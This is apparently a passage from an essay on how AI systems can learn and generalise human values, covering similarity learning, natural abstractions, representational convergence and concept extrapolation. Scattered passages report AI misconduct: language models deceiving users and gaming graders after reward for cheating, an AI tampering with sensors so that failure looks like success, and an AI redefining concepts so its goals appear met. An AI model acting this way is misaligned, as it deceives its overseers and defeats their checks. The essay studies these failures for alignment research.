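Surface details wrongly place the refused blood draw next to the approved one, just as they place the lizard among the plants. The same method might correct this error if people answered enough questions about moral cases. But the teacher had to extend people's choices from 1,854 objects to a large collection of photographs, and it relied on the inductive bias of its own pretraining to do so. That probably works well for animals and vehicles. A teacher that answered questions about new kinds of moral cases would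 itself face the value generalisation problem, and other models would then learn its mistakes along with people's judgements.

### Similarity for a purpose

The models described so far give two items the same similarity on every occasion, although Tversky showed long ago that people don't. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let a context picture $c$ change the measure. The similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ is

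$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^{\top} A_c\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their encodings and a small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context. In one example, the pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model without context treats the dog as the odd one out, because the other two show vehicles. If the context is a deer, people choose the canoe, and so does the context-sensitive model.

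Taking account of context improved accuracy by up to 15%, even for models already trained on human similarity judgements. Some improvement was to be expected, given how Born and colleagues built the test. The original participants had picked the two pictures most similar to a central one, and the researchers treated the central picture as the context and any unchosen picture as the odd one out. A model that ignores the central picture therefore lacks information the participants used. Still, a value learner needs a matrix that changes with the context if consent should count heavily for a needle and not at all for a shop window. Born and colleagues learned such a matrix from data, without anyone listing the features.

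Research on robots has gone further by making similarity depend on what the person wants. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask people to rank three videos of a robot by preference, and count the second-best video as more similar to the best than the worst one is. With an embedding trained on these rankings, they needed only a fifth as many human rankings to adapt robots to people's wishes, such as picking up a bag of crisps by its edges. This saves a lot of time, since 200 rankings for one task took about a day to collect. But the method gives up the separation SIRL aimed for, because the similarities reflect one person's preferences for one task. A user with other wishes may need to start again.

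*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) also makes similarity depend on the person's purpose, but gets the similarities from a language model. The model compares a person's demonstrations with movements the person did not prefer, and describes the difference as an intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets new objects, the language model identifies which of them play the same role as familiar ones under that intent. The robot then applies its old reward as if it were handling the familiar object. Modelling clay counts as similar to a paintbrush if the intent is to pack art supplies, but not if it is to set aside painting supplies. A measure based on words matches the paintbrush to a toothbrush in both cases, and one based on appearance matches it to a scrubbing brush.

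Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. GIFT predicted which of two movements a person would prefer better than methods based on similarity of words or appearance, and better than a language model that matched objects without first inferring an intent. It beat the next best method by about 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. It also worked on a real robot arm in two of the tasks.

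Bobu, who led the work on SIRL, is the senior author of GIFT. In SIRL, people's answers determined what was similar, while in GIFT people only demonstrate what they want. This is much less work for them, but GIFT relies more on the language model. Amin and colleagues warn that the model can describe the intent too narrowly or too broadly, and that their method neither measures its own confidence nor declines to answer when unsure. For example, someone who packs a paintbrush might want to pack art supplies, painting supplies or everything on the desk. A wrong guess about art supplies is easy to correct, but if the intent were "act only with consent", the language model would also have to decide whether a half-sedated patient's nod counts as consent.

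Other recent methods reduce the burden of trading off features. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people name an aspect in their own words and give a preference on that aspect alone. Someone could prefer one movement for its height and another for its distance from the laptop without deciding which matters more. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) includes a separate number for how much each feature influences each answer, and selects pairs of movements that differ in the features the robot still needs to learn about. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) avoids a separate round of questions by learning features from what users do while exploring a robot's behaviour. The first method comes closest to solving the participants' problem in the SIRL study, but someone still has to weight the aspects to combine them into one decision.

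### Whose judgements count

Most of these studies average judgements across people, and an average can describe a view that nobody holds. Suppose half the raters compare cases by privacy and the other half by consent, like the two AI assistants in the diary example. With the similarities used there, the friend's messages are on average equally similar to the diary and the blog (0.55). A similarity-weighted average of the labels is then 0, so the learner predicts neither verdict, even though both groups find the question easy. If 60% of the raters were in one group, the prediction would lean slightly towards that group's verdict.

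People often disagree about how similar even ordinary objects are. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected new judgements in which a participant's choice matched the majority of the others only 62% of the time for broadly different categories and 66% for fine distinctions within a category, but 89% when the question was where a category ends. Their best models agreed with the majority more often than people did on the first kind of question. This is a success if the majority's answer is the best estimate of a shared standard and individual departures are noise. It is less welcome if a minority has a different standard, because the models will then override that minority more consistently than people do.

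Muttenthaler and colleagues train on probabilities instead of majority answers, which preserves some of the disagreement. But a probability of 50% doesn't show whether everyone is unsure or two groups are certain of opposite answers. The right response may depend on which is true, because a learner could ask for more information about the case if everyone is unsure, but needs to determine whom it is serving if there are two groups.

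The choice of participants also matters. Wynn and colleagues recruited English-speaking internet users from the United States and acknowledge that their scores don't represent everyone. The ten people in the SIRL study came from one campus, which may partly explain why an embedding trained on nine of them suited the tenth. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that a model with human-like representations can reproduce or amplify people's social biases. If raters see two job applicants as unlike because of their accents, a learner trained on those ratings will be less likely to generalise a favourable verdict from one to the other, even if nobody labelled an accent as bad.

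A separate metric for each person would avoid averaging, but it takes many more answers. Each similarity survey in the study by Wynn and colleagues had 140 questions, so one person would have to complete nine surveys to compare all 50 actions with one another. A compromise is to learn a shared representation from everyone and then fit a few weights to each person, as a designer might fit weights to an agreed list of features. The representation will include every feature that matters to someone only if the survey has enough people who use each one.

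## Whether human-like similarity arises from ordinary training

If capable learners came to group things as people do anyway, nobody would need to survey people about similarity. Some alignment researchers expect this, arguing that people and AI systems learn about the same world, that some groupings fit that world better than others, and that any good enough learner will find the ones that fit best.

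### The argument from near-optimal learners

Kaj Sotala suggested in *Concept Safety* (2015) that for a given task and kind of data there may be one best way to organise the data, and that learners will tend to find it. He pointed to word embeddings, which give each word a position in a space. A program that has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne" needs something like a dimension for gender. In the space it learns, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody programmed it to be.

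People also seem to arrange concepts in similar ways. In a brain-imaging study that Sotala describes, researchers trained a classifier on the brain activity of all but one participant, recorded while those participants read words for tools and dwellings. The classifier then had to tell from the remaining participant's brain activity whether that person was looking at a picture of a tool or a dwelling. It did so reliably for 8 of the 12 participants. Sotala proposed comparing people with AI systems in a similar way.

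Jacob Cannell, replying to the essay, thought the idea followed from what "optimal" means. He argued that for a fixed dataset, goal and amount of computing power, there is only one optimal solution, apart from different encodings of it. Real learners never reach the optimum, but the closer they get, the less they can differ.

Sotala answered that human-like concepts would require two further assumptions: that the same organisation of data is best for both living cells and digital computers, and that the human brain has evolved something close to it. He thought the first was probably false if taken literally, although engineers could choose not to exploit every advantage of digital hardware. Whether the second held seemed to him to depend on the domain. People combine sight and touch almost as well as statistical theory allows, but he expected the brain to represent abstract mathematics poorly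 because the task is so recent in evolutionary terms. Cannell replied that the visual cortex and artificial vision systems both start by learning to detect stripes and edges, and that most of the brain seems to use one general learning method.

It is unclear what "optimal" would mean for moral concepts. Evolution may have shaped them to help people cooperate in small groups. If so, a learner with a different goal would have no reason to reproduce them, except to predict what people do.

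Cannell's exception for different encodings is also broader than it sounds. Two encodings can contain the same information and still put cases at different distances. In the diary example, using larger numbers to record agreement was alone enough to change a learner's score for the new case. Learners could therefore represent the same features but weight them differently.

Another reader pointed out that the argument covers only learners with the same goal. Sotala later came to think that concepts depend heavily on the task. His example was traditional Polynesian navigation, in which sailors travelling between two islands imagine a third and track its position against the stars. Sailors trained in this method had great difficulty with Western maps, and Western anthropologists had as much difficulty with the method, even though both groups knew the same ocean. Some anthropologists thought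 the third island was a refuge for emergencies, although it could be entirely imaginary.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth developed a more precise version of the idea. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
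- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

His standard example is a box of bouncing balls. Small uncertainties about their positions grow so quickly that the details soon become useless for prediction. The number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box remain useful, so anyone who wants to predict the box's effects on its surroundings will end up using those quantities.

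In reply to Sotala's doubt, Wentworth argued that a mind's values affect which natural concepts it uses, but not which ones are available. He expects the available concepts to be discrete, so that a mind either has the concept "tree" or lacks it, and no other natural concept is almost the same. A critic compared concepts to the best palette of 100 colours for a picture of a dog, which changes slightly with the angle of the picture and with how errors are measured. Wentworth answered that such differences would be slight. Slight differences probably don't matter for trees, but a slight difference in the concept of consent could decide whether a half-sedated patient's nod counts as consent.

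Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can rely on another to have its concept. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

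The first condition, mediation, requires that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither observation gives further information about the other. The second, redundancy, requires that either observation alone determines $\Lambda$, leaving no uncertainty $H$. The temperature of a gas nearly satisfies both conditions. Any large portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in another.

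If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's also satisfies mediation, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob's latent captures all the information that the two observations share, which includes Alice's latent because either observation determines it. Naturalness is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use either observation, $X_1$ or $X_2$, as his latent, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of his only if each observation determines it.

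Natural latents do not always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. Suppose $X_1$ is what a patient says before a procedure, $X_2$ is how the patient reacts afterwards, and half of all patients consent. If the reaction matches the patient's consent 90% of the time, someone who sees only the reaction has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about consent, down from 1 bit. At 99%, this falls to 0.08 bits. Consent is close to a natural latent where people who agreed rarely feel wronged and people who refused nearly always do. It is much further from one among people who tap "agree" without reading, and help with value learning is most needed in cases like these.

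The theorem also guarantees only that Bob has enough information to work out Alice's concept. He might have to extract it from thousands of other variables, and a learner that used his distances might give the concept almost no weight. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's research programme, formalises several of the programme's proofs but criticises its progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

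### Do models agree with one another?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and texts are like those shadows, and networks trained on either would learn to represent the world that both depict.

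They measure agreement between models $A$ and $B$ by comparing nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ items, they find the $k$ other items that each model places closest to it, and calculate what share of these neighbours the two models have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks agreed with one another more than the weaker ones did. Huh and colleagues also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Their explanation is that each additional task rules out some representations, while larger models are more likely to be able to express the best remaining one. This partly answers Sotala's doubt, since a system that had to navigate both ways would need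 both sets of concepts. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for instance, conveys shape but not colour.

Later tests found much less agreement. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note that Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. With so few items, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a collection of that size, Koepke and colleagues found that a vision model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, against about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million items, the average fell to 0.08. Agreement between models of the same type remained stable.

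They illustrate this with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but the models compare cars in different respects, as Goodman's pilot and passengers did with luggage. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed steady as the collection grew. The models therefore group items into similar broad categories but rank them differently within those categories. Newer language models did not continue the trend towards closer agreement.

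Broad agreement does not cover the comparisons that are difficult for a value learner. Two models could both class the approved and the refused blood draws as medical procedures and still disagree about which is closer to the borrowed car.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of agreement rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. One reason is that encodings with more coordinates produce more accidental similarity. Another is that researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 24-layer models give 576 pairs of layers that could score high by chance, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only agreement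 above what the shuffled data produced.

After this correction, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. Models still had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours differed. Koepke and colleagues suspect that even the shared neighbours reflect broad categories, because the collection was about as small as the original one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested 204 pairs of models and found that larger models stood out less for their similarity when the comparison required distances to match more strictly.

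Two learners can rank judged cases identically by their similarity to a new case and still reach opposite verdicts on it, because they differ on how similar those cases are. Suppose the most similar judged case has the label −1 and the next two have the label +1. A learner that assigns them similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 gets a similarity-weighted average of −0.2, while one that assigns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 gets +0.14.

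The question is still open. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models approximately agree up to a rotation when compared by their Jacobians, which describe how a network responds to small changes. A rotation preserves distances, so this is stronger agreement than sharing neighbours. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites evidence that networks develop measurably different representations even when they differ only in their random starting weights. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what the shared representation would be.

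All these tests compare models with other models, and models could agree with each other without agreeing with people. Huh and colleagues cite work in which vision models matched people's judgements of visual similarity without being trained to. But the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested agreed with people about broad categories much less often before training on human judgements than after. Ordinary training had produced partial agreement at best, and the questions were about animals and household objects rather than values.

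### From objects to values

Having the concept of a tree doesn't tell an AI whether to protect trees. Wentworth once gave at least an 85% chance that both his hypothesis holds and the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less certain whether human values themselves are natural abstractions.

There is good reason to expect a language model to learn value concepts anyway, because people's values affect what they write. A model that predicts complaints, apologies and court rulings will do better if it has some concept of consent. But training a model to predict text favours learning everybody's concepts. The single mothers and the older people who used the neighbourhood app meant different things by "fairness", and a model needs both meanings to predict messages from both communities. Its training doesn't single out either meaning as the one it should act on.

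Petersen (2020) argues in *Machines learning values* that an agent pursuing goals has to attend to the relevant aspects of the world, because it cannot keep track of every detail. Which aspects are relevant seems to depend on the agent's goals. If so, an AI could not first learn human concepts from the world and then use them to learn human values. This resembles the circularity in the principle of treating like cases alike. Wentworth's reply to Sotala would also answer Petersen, but only if the world restricts every agent to choosing from a short list of concepts.

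davidad and Alfour, in *Dialogue*, debated in January 2026 whether there is a natural abstraction of good. davidad directs a programme on safeguarded AI at the British research agency ARIA. He believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models went from mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. In his view, the most efficient way to become capable turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. Gabriel Alfour, whose projects aim to slow AI development, holds that neither people nor AI systems have found any such abstraction. He thinks human morals work close to ordinary experience and fail badly outside it.

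Alfour and davidad disagreed about what a discovery would look like. Alfour expects that it would settle some lasting disputes, such as those over abortion and euthanasia, and would show people how to solve coordination problems. davidad compared good with the integral in calculus. People worked out the areas of simple figures many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and calculating one still takes a collection of tricks. Alfour replied that if morality were like integration, whole classes of moral problems would have known solutions. When davidad offered the rights to life and property as examples, Alfour objected that both are full of exceptions that nobody fully understands.

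One disagreement between davidad and Alfour is about a similarity metric. davidad condemns any eugenic policy that shrinks the gene pool, even if it raises average genetic quality, but approves of voluntary measures that expand it. Alfour answered that the line between shrinking and expanding depends almost entirely on one's "weighing and distance functions". Suppose a policy makes a rare gene common and lets two other rare genes die out. Whether the pool has grown depends on how different one thinks the genes are and how much weight one gives each. Two people could share the concept of diversity and still classify the policy differently.

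davidad's confidence comes largely from long conversations with language models. He thinks question-and-answer tests do not capture a model's grasp of good at all, and that people with over 1,000 hours of experience can form a fairly good impression of a new model in about two hours. He also cites emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code changed a model's behaviour far beyond code, as evidence that models can generalise norms broadly. Alfour objected that long conversations change the person as well, and said he would give more weight to placing models in many real moral situations and classifying what they did. This is a serious weakness in davidad's evidence. A model that had learned to predict which answers he would admire would make much the same impression on him as one that had grasped what is good.

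Even if davidad is right, the result might not be what a value learner is meant to produce. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad), he says he doesn't regard human values as the foundation of ethics, and that keeping most of the future under human control would be a mistake. A model that shared his conception of good might therefore correct people's values, whereas a value learner should extend them.

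He also gives human writing a central role. He describes AlphaZero, which mastered board games without learning from human games, as an example of a capable system with no morality. He estimates that a good starting point requires something like gigabits of information, which the training text supplies. On this account, models learn human-like concepts from people who have already sorted the world into kinds and written about it, not merely by being capable learners in the same world. Sotala considered the same objection to his own example of word embeddings, which also come from human sentences.

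However, training on human text doesn't determine how models weigh values. Llama and Gemma both learned from large amounts of it, but the reward models built on them ranked values differently.

### How many dimensions values have

A related argument holds that values are learnable because they are simple. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* suggests that evolution could steer human motivation only through a small number of channels in the brain. People's values might then depend on about ten underlying features instead of a thousand or more. The essay estimates the effect with a formula by Abbeel and Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features. The formula gives a number $m$ of demonstrations that is enough to learn from:

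$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2} \ln \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss in performance, $\delta$ is the probability of failure, and $\gamma$ sets how many steps ahead matter. The results below use $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Steps ahead that matter | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
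| About 100 ($\gamma = 0.99$) | 120 million | 21 billion |

By the formula, ten features need 177 times fewer demonstrations than a thousand. The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one, so a learner might manage with far fewer in either case, and the true saving could be larger or smaller. The essay, however, treats 21 billion demonstrations as the minimum for complex values, which would make learning them hopeless.

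The formula also assumes that the learner already knows which features to use, but searching for them takes fewer labels than one might expect. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten features from a thousand. Even then, by the bound on picking the best of $M$ candidates, 10,000 held-out labels would keep the margin of error to 5.3 percentage points. This guarantee covers only new cases from the same source, and the search can find the right ten features only if they are among the thousand.

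The essay cites, as evidence that values have few dimensions, a study in which four components of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training. One commenter added that a single direction in a model often controls emergent misalignment. Another replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number, because the direction works only when the rest of the network already contains the concept. The second commenter also objected that simple rewards in the brain don't imply simple values, because what people learn also depends on everything they experience.

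The elephant objection defeats the claim that values themselves are simple, but not the more useful claim that a few labels may be enough to select the part of a network that represents what people care about, if the network already has one. The essay proposes testing this by checking whether additional comparisons soon stop improving predictions of people's choices. According to the essay, the improvement should level off after roughly 150 comparisons if there are about ten dimensions.

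### Having a concept and being guided by it

Someone who says a model "understands" human values may mean that it contains a human-like concept of them, that its reward or goals use this concept, or that the concept remains accurate when an AI searches hard for ways to satisfy it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim that models contain such concepts has the most support. In the experiment with fifty everyday actions, most of the chat models almost never chose an immoral action. The convergence studies also support the claim for broad categories, but they leave fine distinctions in doubt.

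A model can contain a concept without acting on it. One of Sotala's readers worried in 2015 that an AI would learn that "good" is a word its programmers say, and would force them to say it. Another answered that the training set could include pictures of torture labelled "bad", and that with enough varied examples the intended meaning would become the simplest one. But a capable model probably has concepts of both what is good and what its raters will call good, and the two match on almost every label. Greater capability does not remove the ambiguity, because the model also gets better at predicting its raters.

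*Convergence of abstractions* proposes building an AI whose target is the concept of human values in its own world model. It argues that this would be simpler than defining values from scratch, but far from a sufficient plan for safety. A model can have the relevant information without following it, as Højmark and colleagues found with later versions of o3, which sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. davidad accepts that models still often deceive their users, particularly when writing code. He blames reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, and compares the models to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in an exam. If he is right, good behaviour depends on later training as well as on a model's concepts.

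The claim about strong optimisation has the least support. A commenter called orthonormal told Sotala he was worried that an AI would consider a vast number of unfamiliar actions, and that choosing the best-scoring one would tend to select a case that its concept misclassifies. He was not worried about an AI failing to see familiar suffering as bad.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem. Suppose a model scores actions correctly, except that one action in 10,000 is harmful and scores higher than any good one. Testers who check 1,000 random actions have a 90% chance of finding no errors. An AI that searches 100,000 actions for the highest score will almost certainly find a harmful one and choose it.

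A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that neural networks seem less likely than human perception to treat nearly identical inputs alike, so an attacker can change how a picture is classified by altering it very slightly. An image classifier can therefore do well on ordinary photographs and still fail when someone searches for its mistakes.

An AI might also revise its concepts in ways that make its goals look easier to achieve. Petersen warns that a system can learn new abstractions because they help it reach its goals, or because they make the goals appear to have been reached, and that the two cases are hard to tell apart. For example, an AI that handles complaints might group customers who have given up writing with customers whose problems it has solved. The grouping would even help it predict which customers will write again.

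## Extending values to situations of a new kind

Kaj Sotala, who suggested that capable learners may organise their concepts as people do, also described a case in which having people's concepts is not enough. The inhabitants of a flat world have drawn a rectangle around an area that nobody may enter, and they then discover that space has a third dimension. The forbidden area could extend upwards without limit, extend up to a certain height, or cover only the surface. Everything the inhabitants have said about the rectangle fits all three readings, because they were talking about places at height zero.

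This problem arose in property law when people began to fly. Landowners had clear boundaries on the ground, and an old legal maxim said they also owned everything above it. Under that maxim, every flight over private land would have been a trespass. Courts and legislators eventually limited how far up ownership goes. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), a couple who kept chickens sued over military aircraft that crossed their land at about 83 feet. The Supreme Court rejected the maxim but held that landowners own as much of the air as they can occupy or use, and that flights this low had taken some of the couple's property. The Court relied on the purpose of owning land, which can't be worked out from the boundaries alone.

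An AI could face the same gap in a rule such as "stay inside this box". Sotala imagines an AI that gains an intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics and finds a way out that doesn't break the rule as it now understands it. People's conceptual spaces gain dimensions as well. For example, children learn to tell the volume of a liquid from its height in the glass only at about age five.

### Leaving the space of the judged cases

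The rectangle is a problem of hyperpolation, a term that Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, introduced for predictions outside the space that contains the data. Ord treats each case as a point and considers weighted sums of the judged points, with weights that add up to 1. If no weight may be negative, these sums fill the region between the points. If the weights can take any value, the sums fill the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that runs through the points. Ord's three kinds of prediction are:

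- Interpolation: the new point lies in the region between the judged points.
- Extrapolation: the new point lies outside that region but in the same flat space.
- Hyperpolation: the new point lies outside the flat space altogether.

With judged points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 0), a prediction for (2, 0) is interpolation, one for (6, 0) is extrapolation and one for (2, 3) is hyperpolation.

The new coordinate has the same value in every judged case, so the labels don't constrain its weight in a similarity metric. Even if a designer fixes the weight, standard learners make different predictions. Suppose a learner is trained on two ground-level labels, one forbidding crossing a certain spot (−1) and one allowing the use of a road 2 units away (+1). The table gives predictions for something directly above the forbidden spot, with height and horizontal distance weighted equally.

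| Height | Similarity-weighted average, similarity $e^{-d^2}$ | Similarity-weighted average, similarity $e^{-d}$ | Gaussian process, kernel $e^{-d^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.76 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.96 | −0.39 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.96 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

All three learners classify the spot on the ground as forbidden. In the first column of predictions, every point above it is also forbidden, however high. In the next column, the predictions move towards the average of the labels as height increases, and the Gaussian process's prediction soon becomes neutral. None of the learners places a boundary where the landowner's use of the air ends, because use is not one of the coordinates.

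Ord accepts that hyperpolation has infinitely many solutions and no canonical way to pick one, but points out that the same is true of interpolation and extrapolation, where people manage by preferring smooth or simple answers. In his main example, scientists measure a curve along a line and find that it follows $\cos\sqrt{x^2 + 400}$. The 400 looks arbitrary. Replacing it with $y^2$ gives $\cos\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, a pattern of circular ripples whose slice at $y = -20$ is the original curve. The whole pattern has a simpler formula than the slice, which is a reason to believe in the pattern. Ord thinks cases like this may be the only ones with a best answer other than extending the old values unchanged.

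Moral rules can contain unexplained constants like the 400. A learner that has seen only healthy patients might conclude that people can consent to treatment once they turn 16. A rule based on how well the patient understands the treatment would not need that number, and it would also handle the case of a sedated adult, whose consent the age rule would always accept. But the age limit could instead come from a rule about parental authority, which gives no reason to doubt the sedated adult's consent.

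There is no such clue in the rectangle. The simplest extension is the column without a roof, which the Supreme Court rejected. One of Sotala's readers was also wary of simplicity because very short programs can behave in ways that look wild to people. An AI that extended its concepts by the shortest program might therefore produce extensions that nobody could understand.

Some AI systems hyperpolate well. A model that turns a photograph into a short film has to predict along the dimension of time, although the photograph shows a single instant. Ord explains that the model learned to do this because developers trained it on many films, each an example of a picture extended in time. A value learner could likewise study how people extended ownership after the aeroplane was invented. But history contains far fewer such episodes than there are films, and the learner would still have to decide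 which of them a new case resembles.

### When the features of a concept come apart

Many situations are new because features that used to go together have separated. Stuart Armstrong named this "model splintering" in 2020. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart went along with permanent unconsciousness and a decaying brain. Advances in medicine separated these features. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for stopping their patients' hearts. People now generally define death by the brain, and they would have to revise the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

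The proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to the new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues think every concept outside mathematics can splinter, because each refers to a collection of correlated features. Goals splinter too. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

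The hardest part of extending a concept while keeping "as much of its meaning as possible" is deciding which parts of the meaning matter most. For example, a definition of death based on the heart is easy to apply and matches centuries of usage, while one based on the brain preserves the fact that the dead don't come back. Preferring the brain-based definition is a judgement about what matters in death, and it can't be derived from data about hearts and brains. In Armstrong's approach, an AI works out the candidate extensions and people choose among them.

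### Forming several extensions and choosing one

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) turn this approach into an algorithm in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The algorithm starts with labelled cases on which two or more concepts always match, as agreement and understanding do in the diary example, and unlabelled new cases on which they sometimes differ.

1. Train two classifiers to fit the labelled cases.
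2. Run both on the new cases and find the ones on which they already disagree most.
3. Train them to disagree more confidently on those cases while still fitting the labels, and repeat.
4. Ask people to label a few of the disputed cases, and keep the classifier that matches.

Suppose that on a disputed case the first classifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to "forbidden" and the second assigns 0.7 to "allowed". The extra loss is $-\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.7 = 0.87$. It falls to 0.21 when both probabilities reach 0.9, so training makes the classifiers disagree more confidently. The last step, choosing between the classifiers, can take only a few labels. If one of them is right about the disputed cases and people label each case correctly 90% of the time, a majority of five labels picks the right classifier 99% of the time.

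*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) had already proposed a method of this kind, DivDis, which trains the classifiers to give statistically independent answers. This works best if the two concepts differ on half of the new cases. Another method, D-BAT, trains the classifiers to disagree on all of them. If agreement and understanding differ in only 100 of 1,000 new acts, D-BAT pushes one classifier to reverse its answer on the other 900, where both concepts give the same answer. ACE avoids this by requiring disagreement on only a minimum share of cases, which the designer sets.

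Daniels and colleagues varied the true share of disputed cases in six sets of pictures and texts. A version of ACE that assumed at least 10% did best when the true share was 10%, and a version that assumed 50% did best at 50% and above but poorly below it. They also used Waterbirds, a standard collection in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. After ordinary training, a classifier got 84.7% of the birds right, but only 51.1% for the hardest combination of bird and background. The 50% version of ACE raised these figures to 92.8% and 70.9%, slightly ahead of DivDis. ACE's other classifier identified the background correctly 90.7% of the time, against 72.9% for DivDis, so ACE separated bird type from background more cleanly.

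Another of their tests is closer to value learning. An AI has to tell whether an outcome is really good, such as a diamond still being in its vault, or whether someone has tampered with the sensors so that it only looks good. The sensors are always accurate on the labelled data, so "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" fit equally well. On the diamond task, ACE distinguished real successes from fake ones almost as well as the best existing method. On a second task, with generated stories, it clearly beat the baseline methods but not the best existing method. That method looks for evidence of tampering in the separate sensors. ACE ignores their individual readings, so ACE might still work if an AI never left traces of failed attempts to tamper. These tests used small language models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

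The results support the first three steps of the procedure more than the fourth. In the picture and text tests, Daniels and colleagues used the answer key to decide which classifier had learned which concept, so the tests don't show how well people would choose. People may find it much harder to say whether a man who signed without reading has consented than to answer an easy question, such as whether a bird is a water bird.

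A more basic problem is that the classifiers may disagree about the wrong thing. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT and proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. For example, there are seven ways to label four new cases such that no two labellings agree on more than two cases and none gets more than two right. The number of possible labellings doubles with each new case, so a learner can't try them all. The methods work because of the network's inductive bias.

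The experiments support this. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Training up to five classifiers instead of two did not eliminate this loss. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled data fixed and changed only the unlabelled cases. With one set, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and a more elaborate one 56.7%, barely better than guessing. With the other set, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the elaborate one rose to 77.0%.

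ACE copes with different shares of disputed cases better than the methods Benoit and colleagues tested, but it also depends on the network's bias. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers can disagree on the basis of unrelated features. Citing the natural abstraction hypothesis, they also assume that the boundaries of human concepts run through sparse regions of the network's representation, where few cases lie. This assumption fits birds, since hardly any bird is halfway between a duck and a sparrow. But the boundary of informed consent probably runs through a crowded region, because understanding comes in degrees and many people half-read what they sign.

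### Armstrong's programme of 2026

In August 2026, Armstrong proposed a research programme on value generalisation that goes beyond classifiers. He distinguishes three ways in which a system can extend what it has learned:

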